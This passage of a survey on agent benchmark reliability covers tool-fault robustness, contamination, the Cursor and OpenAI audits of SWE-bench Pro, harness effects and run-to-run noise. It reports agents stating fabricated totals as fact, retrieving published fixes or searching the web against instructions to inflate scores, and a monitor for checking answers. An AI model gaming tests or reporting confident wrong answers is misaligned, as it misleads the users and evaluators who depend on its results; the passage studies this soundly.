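{"origin": "hotel", "target": "expo", "departure": "09:00"}
```

The model chose the wrong tool, though these arguments suit that tool. A grader that compares them with the reference reports an argument error because `"profile": "metro"` is missing. The tracing program works backward and records a wrong tool choice instead.

About 90% of the failures with altered requests began with the wrong tool, even though many looked like argument errors. This difference matters to a developer who wants to fix them. On 30 of these tasks, telling GPT-5.4 mini to reason carefully about the arguments left its score unchanged at 21. On another 30 tasks, with altered interfaces, adding clear names beside the disguised ones raised its score from 21 to 30. The second result is less informative because the clear names largely undo the alteration.

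Tracing a failure to one error isn't always enough to explain it. In a check of 98 failed attempts, correcting the error the program had identified would have made 71 succeed, but none of the 22 with several independent errors.

The low score for altered outputs may also understate how well models handle them. The hardest change removed information from the tool's result, and average success was only 14.2%. A person who checked 60 of these cases could recover at least part of the answer in 68% of them, but in only 35% of the most severe ones. The grader still expected the original answer, so a model that correctly reported missing data would fail. Without this type of change, average success with altered outputs rises to about 56%, still the lowest of the four groups.

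When a tool failed while running, the models correctly judged whether to try again 94.9% of the time, but they picked the right final result only 73.8% of the time. Given several partial or outdated results, they often kept the wrong one.

Combining two changes lowered success further. At medium severity, models succeeded 44.8% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the harder of the two changes alone. If the changes caused failures independently, we would expect roughly 55%, so the combination seems to add some difficulty of its own. At high severity, success was 20%, about what independent failures would produce.

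### Training a model on damaged tools

For *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou and colleagues altered 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks in 22 ways, each tied to a bug report from real agent software or to published research. In one report, two MCP servers offered tools with the same name and the software froze. In another, an agent waited forever for a slow tool because the default setting had no time limit.

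The 21 models' scores fell by roughly 40 points when tool information was misleading, about 30 when there were runtime errors, and usually 10 to 20 when a similar tool, or one with the same name, was added. Typing errors and rephrasings lowered scores only slightly. A typical misleading tool has "Budget" or "Fast" in its name but a description that lists a higher cost. The models often relied on the name, as GPT-4 did when Ye and colleagues shuffled the names of tools.

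Larger models weren't reliably better at coping with errors. Runtime errors lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 29 points and Qwen3-32B's by 38. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) similarly reports that OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model kept no larger share of its normal score than the 20-billion-parameter one. The choice of agent software made more difference than model size.

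Zhou and colleagues also tried to remove the weakness through training. They used *domain randomization*, a technique from robotics in which a robot practices in simulations with varied friction, weights and lighting so that the real world seems like another variation. They kept the code and the 3-billion-parameter model of ToolRL, the reinforcement-learning method that rewards calls for matching a reference. They replaced its 4,000 clean training examples with about as many altered ones, covering 16 of the 22 alterations, and called the result ToolRL-DR.

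The training examples contained no runtime errors, because these appear only after the model makes a call and the fixed examples ended with the call. Even so, the trained model lost 23 points to runtime errors, compared with 31.5 for the original. The loss from misleading tool information fell from 45 points to 33, and accuracy on clean tasks stayed at about 64%.

The transfer to runtime errors is valuable because developers can't anticipate every error that real services will return. To see what the model had learned, we can work out what it did after each of the 1,194 errors in the test:

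| Response to the error | ToolRL | ToolRL-DR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 386 | 492 |
| Wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| No call | 380 | 240 |

The trained model gave up far less often, and most of the extra attempts succeeded. However, the test replaces only the first call's result with an error. A correct second call always earns full credit, even if the error was a refusal of access, which retrying rarely fixes in real use. The experiment therefore shows that the model became more persistent, but not that it became better at telling which errors are worth a second try.

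### Why the two benchmarks seem to disagree

In *ToolRobustBench*, altered requests lowered scores by 21 points, but altered tool interfaces lowered them by only 6. The pattern was reversed in *AgentRobustBench*, where misleading tool information lowered scores by about 40 points, and typing errors and rephrasings lowered them by less than 5.

The likely explanation is that the two benchmarks make different changes under similar headings. *ToolRobustBench* disguises a tool's name or makes its description vaguer, but it doesn't describe a wrong tool as the better choice. Its altered requests leave out details or contradict themselves, while a request with a typing error still contains everything the model needs. In both benchmarks, models cope well when a change keeps the information they need and badly when it removes information or points them toward the wrong answer.

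Runtime errors lower scores by about 30 points on both benchmarks, but this agreement is partly a coincidence, because one benchmark mainly tests whether the model tries again and the other mainly tests whether it can work out what happened.

*AgentRobustBench* tests open models with up to 32 billion parameters and one commercial model, o4-mini from 2025. *ToolRobustBench* tests stronger models, but none of the leading ones of late 2026. Each test in both benchmarks covers a single tool-calling episode, and their authors chose how often each fault occurs, so a developer can't use the scores to predict how often an agent will fail in real use.

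### Visible errors and plausible wrong results

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested longer tasks by adding one fault to conversations from BFCL. The tool returned either an error message or a correctly formatted result with wrong content, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing an item.

The six models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the attempts with an error message, but in only 58.8% of those with a wrong value. Even the lower figure overstates how well they did, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable cases where nothing was wrong. Adding an instruction to check every result made no measurable difference for the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 on which Kraishan tried it. (A language model judged the agents' written replies, so an agent that noticed a problem without mentioning it would count as having missed it.)

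In the reliability tests by Rabanser and colleagues, about 90% of the faults were visible errors, such as timeouts and rate limits, and the other 10% were partial, malformed or empty results. This helps explain why most agents handled tool failures well.

A wrong value that the agent accepts can end up in its answer. In Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, one agent received only half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000. The true figure was $48,750. The researchers ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases, for a total of 2,100 attempts with faults:

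| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong answer stated as fact (%) | Admitted failure or gave no result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6 | 5.5 | 26.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9 | 19.0 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9 | 25.9 | 55.2 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but stated a wrong answer as fact more than three times as often. For a company that acts on the answers, this difference matters more than the five-point gap between their success rates.

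The kind of fault also made a large difference. Attempts ended in a confident wrong answer 38.3% of the time when a tool returned partial data, but 15.3% of the time when the system denied access to a file. Most agents that were denied access admitted that they couldn't get the data. The agents rarely questioned incomplete or garbled results, and in 91% of the attempts with such results, they repeated the call at most once.

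Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, a second model supported by ordinary code. The code checks whether the values in the answer appear in the tool results and recalculates sums and averages. With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. But these checks would probably have passed the $32,000 answer, because it is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. To catch the error, the agent or the monitor would have to find out how many rows the table should have.

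The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from reasoning in writing, confident wrong answers became 8.3 points more common. Yet Kraishan found that reasoning versions of models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than ordinary versions, though they were more likely to change their next action. The ordinary versions also had instructions to work step by step, so some written reasoning may help even if thinking for longer adds nothing.

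### Retry, correct or stop

Noticing an error is only useful if the agent responds correctly. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) distinguishes three responses. The agent should repeat the call if a service is temporarily unavailable, fill in any empty argument, and stop and tell the user if access requires a token it doesn't have.

Open models often fail even in the simplest case, where a temporary error means they should repeat the call. Five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated it at most 37% of the time. Woo and colleagues then had the software restate the error in a new user message and add a sentence on what to do next. On the ToolMaze benchmark, this raised success after visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. On Kraishan's tasks, the change made no measurable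 difference.

Repeating a call can also do damage. Suppose an agent creates a support ticket and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If it tries again, the customer has two tickets, so the agent should first check whether the ticket exists.

The best evidence on current frontier agents comes from *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026), which had agents read files, create exactly one issue in a private copy of GitLab, write a report and verify the result. The faults included requests that never reached GitLab and changes that GitLab made without the agent receiving confirmation. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the right final state in 84 of 96 attempts, which was every attempt where recovery was possible. GPT-6.1 Sol also succeeded in every recoverable attempt with a known outcome. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 67 attempts.

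These results are encouraging, but the tasks were easy in two respects. The harness had an automatic recovery policy, and Gupta didn't test the agents without it. The prompt also supplied the exact text of the issue and report, so the agents never had to judge whether the data they read was complete.

Advice intended to help could make even a frontier agent perform worse. In an earlier experiment, Gupta compared advice containing a list of unfinished steps and recovery rules with a neutral message offering one more turn. The advice lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate by 7.9 points, and every loss occurred during a burst of server errors. GPT-4o mini's success rate fell by 8.3 points. In all 20 cases where GPT-4o mini failed with the advice but succeeded with the neutral message, it had met a rate limit of one or five seconds. The advice told it to report the task as incomplete if a required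 step remained blocked, and it stopped without making another call.

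## What else moves a score: leaked answers, faulty tasks, harness and hardware

In Gupta's experiment, a few lines of advice lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate by almost 8 points. Many other things change a score without changing the skill it is meant to measure. An agent may find a test's answers online, for example, or the computer running the test may be short of memory. These effects can be larger than the gaps between the leading models.

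### Answers that agents find during a test

A model may have seen a benchmark's answers in training. An agent with web access can also find them while it takes the test.

The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports such cases in BrowseComp runs of Claude Opus 4.6. In the multi-agent test, an improved detection program flagged 11 answers that came from benchmark material instead of research. Anthropic blocked the sources and repeated the 11 questions, and the agents still got 8 right. The other three, out of 1,266 questions in the test, lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the single-agent test, Anthropic marked three flagged answers as wrong without repeating the questions, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Repeating the questions is fairer, because an agent that found a leaked answer might have found it by research anyway. If Anthropic had marked all 11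 multi-agent answers as wrong, the score would have dropped to 85.9%.

Leaks are more common with questions that many websites have copied. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, on medical exam questions. It opened a page containing the answer for 24% of the questions in the older benchmark MedMCQA, but for only 1% in the newer MedXpertQA. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another old benchmark.

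It is less clear how much this raises scores. Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4%. That figure matches their result on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 and 20.8% on the 77 where its search results showed no sign of the benchmark. But it opened a page with the answer for only three of the 149 questions, which can explain at most 2 points of the difference. The rest could be chance, or the 77 questions may have been harder. On MedMCQA, the agent did better on the questions without any sign of a leak.

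### Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro is a test of programming agents, with 731 public tasks from the history of real software projects. The agent gets a project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and its changes have to pass tests it can't see. The project's developers have already made each change, so the solution is often public.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a programming agent. A model read all 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without being told which attempts had passed. By its classification, Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix instead of working one out in 63% of the successful attempts. Cursor then reran the test with restricted access to the web and to the projects' history. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own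 model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

The 63% corresponds to about 55 of the original 87 points, but the score fell by only 14, so Opus 4.8 could solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without the known fix. Some of the 14 points may have been lost because the restrictions also removed legitimate help, such as online documentation.

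The restrictions changed the ranking as well. These are scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar test with projects in several programming languages:

| Model | Usual access (%) | Restricted access (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, max effort | 91.2 | 82.0 | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | 79.0 | 75.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 77.8 | 74.4 | 3.4 |
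| Claude Opus 4.6, max effort | 76.3 | 76.1 | 0.3 |

Of these five models, Composer 2.5 drops from second place to last, and Opus 4.6 rises from last to second. Jain concludes that newer models retrieve known fixes far more often than older ones, though the gaps were generally smaller for GPT models. Agents also tried to retrieve known fixes more often when Cursor's prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

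### When looking something up is part of the job

People read a SWE-bench Pro score as a measure of how well a model fixes bugs that nobody has fixed yet, so the score is misleading if the agent copies a fix the project has already published. In ordinary work, using that fix would probably be the best solution. A programmer would search the web for it too, and an agent that does the same and says where the fix came from has served its user well.

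A reasonable rule is that a source is legitimate if an agent could expect to find something like it for a new problem. Documentation and forum posts about an error message meet this standard. A published fix for the same bug usually fails it, as does any page that lists a benchmark's answers. On BrowseComp, where the whole task is looking things up, a library catalogue that names the author of an obscure novel is legitimate because anyone with the same question could use it.

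An agent that looks for a solution online during Terminal-Bench disobeys an instruction and inflates its score.

Cutting off the web prevents most leaks, but then the test no longer measures how well an agent uses the web. Private tasks avoid this problem, and Cursor prefers its own set, drawn from code that isn't public. But outsiders can't check private tasks for faults, and public ones have turned out to have many.

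### Tasks that test the wrong thing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound test. A task should be solvable if and only if the agent has the skill in question, and the grader should pass an attempt if and only if it solved the task. The paper's Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these conditions into specific checks, such as whether the test environment will stay the same over time and whether the agent could reach the reference answers. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven violated the first condition and seven the second. None met all the checklist's criteria for reporting results.

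In one of their examples, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than GPT-4o's 35%, because in many of them, such as the one about reservation EHGLP3, the correct response is to refuse. The same agent passes only 6% of the retail tasks.

A benchmark should therefore report the do-nothing score alongside the others. But testers can't subtract 38 points from every agent's score, because an agent that tries to help can fail tasks that an idle one would pass, as GPT-4o mini did when it cancelled EHGLP3.

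The checklist turned up faults in other benchmarks that push scores in both directions:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (programs for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape | About 31 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | The agent isn't fully separated from the grader's tests | 100% possible without solving a task |
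| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant extra answers and accepts some empty ones | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, tasks in the Chrome browser | Websites have changed since the release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

Audits, including those behind WebArena Verified, found that WebArena's graders also reject many successful attempts. The two kinds of error can partly cancel out in an average score, but a particular agent's score can still be wrong.

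### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro to replace SWE-bench Verified, an earlier benchmark it considered flawed. Within eight months, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew the recommendation.

An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 unflagged tasks, so the true share could be higher.

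Some tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need, and some instructions omit requirements that the tests check. A few instructions point to the wrong behavior. Other tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers considered inadequate tests of this kind the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

A model can score 80% on a benchmark with 30% broken tasks because some broken tasks can still be passed. Weak tests make a task easier, and a solution can pass an overly strict test by chance. An agent that copies the published fix will nearly always pass, because the project's developers wrote the tests to check that fix. Leaked answers therefore probably help most on faulty tasks.

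Faulty tasks may also explain part of Cursor's result. The engineers found that about a quarter of the tasks have a main fault other than weak tests. An agent that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 75%, close to the 73.0% that Opus 4.8 scored with restricted access. Some of the 14 points it lost may have come from tasks that nobody could reliably solve from the instructions alone.

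Like SWE-bench Pro, other benchmarks have had many faulty tasks. Nearly a third of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 needed repairs, and almost half of τ-bench's original airline tasks had faults.

### One model, two harnesses

Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard for version 2.1 includes several models that testers ran both in their developer's harness and in Terminus 2, the benchmark's neutral one. Terminal-Bench lists these scores:

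| Model | Developer's harness (%) | Terminus 2 (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4 (Codex) | 78.2 | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1 (Claude Code) | 80.4 | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 (Claude Code) | 74.6 | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7 (Claude Code) | 66.1 | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7 (Gemini CLI) | 70.3 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3 (Gemini CLI) | 74.4 | −8.1 |

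Gemini 3 Pro scores almost 13 points below Opus 4.8 when each model runs in its developer's harness, but the two are practically equal in Terminus 2. Developers usually get higher scores from their own models, though Gemini 3 Pro's results show that a company's harness can also lower its model's score.

Some gaps are much larger. In Snorkel AI's comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 77.3% in Codex and 54.8% in Terminus 2, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 66.1% and 36.9%. Buchanan and colleagues found that such large gaps closed when agents had more time, so slow progress probably explains much of the difference.

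Studies disagree on how much harnesses matter. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The contrast is partly due to the choice of models, since any six chosen for being about equally good will have similar scores.

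More capable models don't necessarily depend less on the harness. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found that switching harnesses changed one Claude Opus model's score by up to 28 points on the harder tasks in GAIA, a test for general assistants. On those tasks, the most capable Claude model gained the most from a structured harness, contrary to his prediction that more capable models would be less sensitive.

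By contrast, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that changing the harness around the same model moved the score by only 0 to 8 points, with most differences too small to distinguish from zero. But the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, so a harness that barely changes the score can still make an agent far more expensive to use.

Small tests can't settle how much the harness affects a score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the harness shifted GPT-4o's score by four tasks on a set of 15 τ-bench retail tasks, but noise in a single trial could shift it by two.

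### A standard harness or the product people use?

*The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard harness to a wind tunnel. Engineers compare two wings in the same air flow, rather than on different aircraft in different weather, so that any difference must come from the wings.

Small choices in a harness can change scores in ways that look like differences in skill. If a model writes a tool call with an extra comma, a strict parser counts the call as failed, while a lenient one repairs it. One harness may also keep an early result that another removes to save context. BFCL's prompt has about 200 words, while the prompt in smolagents, a general-purpose harness, has about 2,000, including worked examples and a planning procedure.

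The argument for testing the product is that nobody uses a model without a harness. A company choosing between Codex and Claude Code wants to know which completes more of its work, and a score from a neutral harness such as Terminus 2 doesn't show that. A neutral harness may also be unfair to some models. Anthropic trains Claude on particular tool schemas, for example, so a harness with different ones puts it at a disadvantage. Epoch AI therefore recommends comparing models in a standard harness and testing leading products to find out what the best agents can do.

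Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used about 30,000 attempts on 22 benchmarks to measure how reliably leaderboards rank models, both on their own and paired with a particular harness. Their scale runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the ranking doesn't depend on which tasks or harnesses the testers happened to use. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and harness. For models on their own it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, so a leaderboard that ranks these pairs reliably is often poor evidence about the models in them.

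More tasks don't help much. For a benchmark with $n_T$ tasks and $n_H$ harnesses, the reliability of a ranking of models is

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MH}^2}{n_H} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T n_H}},$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models that holds across tasks and harnesses. The terms $\sigma_{MT}^2$ and $\sigma_{MH}^2$ measure how far a model's relative strength depends on the task and on the harness, and $\sigma_e^2$ is everything else. As the number of tasks grows, the second and fourth terms in the denominator shrink to zero, but the harness term stays.

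If $\sigma_{MH}^2$ is half of $\sigma_M^2$, reliability with one harness can't rise above 0.67, however many tasks are used. With four harnesses, the limit is 0.89. On the leaderboards that Hardy and colleagues analyzed, an infinite number of similar tasks would have added at most 0.10 to reliability, because most of the benchmarks used only two or three harnesses. For ranking models, the money is usually better spent on a second harness or a different benchmark than on more tasks. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

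### Memory limits and faulty connections

The same model and harness can get different scores on different computers. Anthropic discovered this when its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped any container that exceeded that amount, even for a moment, whereas the leaderboard's system allowed short peaks.

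In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits, with the same Claude model and harness each time. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strictly enforced ones. Crashes and other infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

Raising the resources to about three times the recommended amount cut errors to 2.1%, but the success rate rose by no more than chance could explain, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while success rose by almost 4 points, because the agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory. On a statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of Python packages, which under a tight limit uses up the memory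 before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves, without the packages.

Agents that use few resources do better under a tight resource limit, while a generous one favors agents that make good use of what they have. Either is reasonable to test, as long as the report states the limit. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, providing five times as much memory raised scores by only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt any lead of less than 3 points unless the two tests had the same documented settings. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to choose the resources for version 4.0.

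Reaching a model through another company's servers can also lower its score. Epoch AI found that some providers returned errors, cut answers short or ignored the requested reasoning effort, and that providers served new models worse than established ones. Unless the tester notices, these faults are counted as the model's failures. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the one most testers use.

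### Running the same test twice

Even with the same computer, model and harness, a second run gives a different score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open models with two harnesses and two temperature settings (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 trajectories.

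The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a developer who ran the test once before and once after a change could see a 3-point improvement that the change didn't cause.

Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most likely token, didn't remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers group requests still cause small differences. A temperature of 0 can also lower the score. In one harness, it reduced DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

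Small differences grow because each token influences the next. In two runs of one task, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

Runs have more opportunities to diverge on longer tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes a model whose score on one business-software task ranged from 0 to 0.679, although the software started in the same state every time.

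Averaging several runs reduces the noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of $\Delta$ points at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs of each agent, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. With the median value that Bjarnason and colleagues found, 1.5 points, an improvement of 5 points takes 2 runs, one of 2 points takes 9, and one of a single point takes 36. These numbers are for 500 tasks. A smaller benchmark usually needs more runs.

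### What lead means anything on 89 tasks?

Suppose agent A solves 74 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 in a single run, and agent B solves 69. Their scores are 83.1% and 77.5%, so A leads by 5.6 points. If we treat the tasks as a random sample of the work we care about, the 95% confidence interval for A's score is

$$0.831 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.831 \times 0.169}{89}} = 0.831 \pm 0.078,$$

or 75% to 91%. B's interval is slightly wider, and together they give the lead a margin of 11.6 points, twice the lead itself.

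This is too pessimistic, because both agents attempted the same tasks. The tasks that both solved or both failed don't affect the lead. Suppose A solved 10 tasks that B failed, and B solved 5 that A failed. The margin for the lead is then

$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{10 + 5 - (10-5)^2/89}}{89} = 0.084.$$

The lead is 5.6 ± 8.4 points, a range that still includes zero. With 15 such disagreements, A would have to win at least 12 to be clearly ahead, which would give it a lead of about 10 points.

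Terminal-Bench does better than this by running every task five times. It reports GPT-5.5's two scores as 83.4 ± 2.2 in Codex and 78.2 ± 2.4 in Terminus 2, and Snorkel AI describes such margins as 95% confidence intervals. The margin for the difference is

$$\sqrt{2.2^2 + 2.4^2} = 3.3,$$

so Codex's lead is 5.2 ± 3.3 points, more than chance between runs can easily explain. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5's lead of 0.3 points over Claude Fable 5 has a margin of 3.0 and means nothing.

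These margins are too small to include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. A lead must be more than about 3 points to be likely to reappear on the same 89 tasks, and even then it might not reappear on 89 new ones.

The error margins also assume equal conditions. In Snorkel AI's later table, GPT-6 Astra scores 87.4 ± 1.8 and Claude Fable 5 scores 83.8 ± 2.3, a lead of 3.6 ± 2.9 points. That lead is just large enough that chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. But Astra ran in Codex and Fable 5 in Claude Code, and switching the harness to Terminus 2 was enough to lower GPT-5.5's score by more than 3.6 points.
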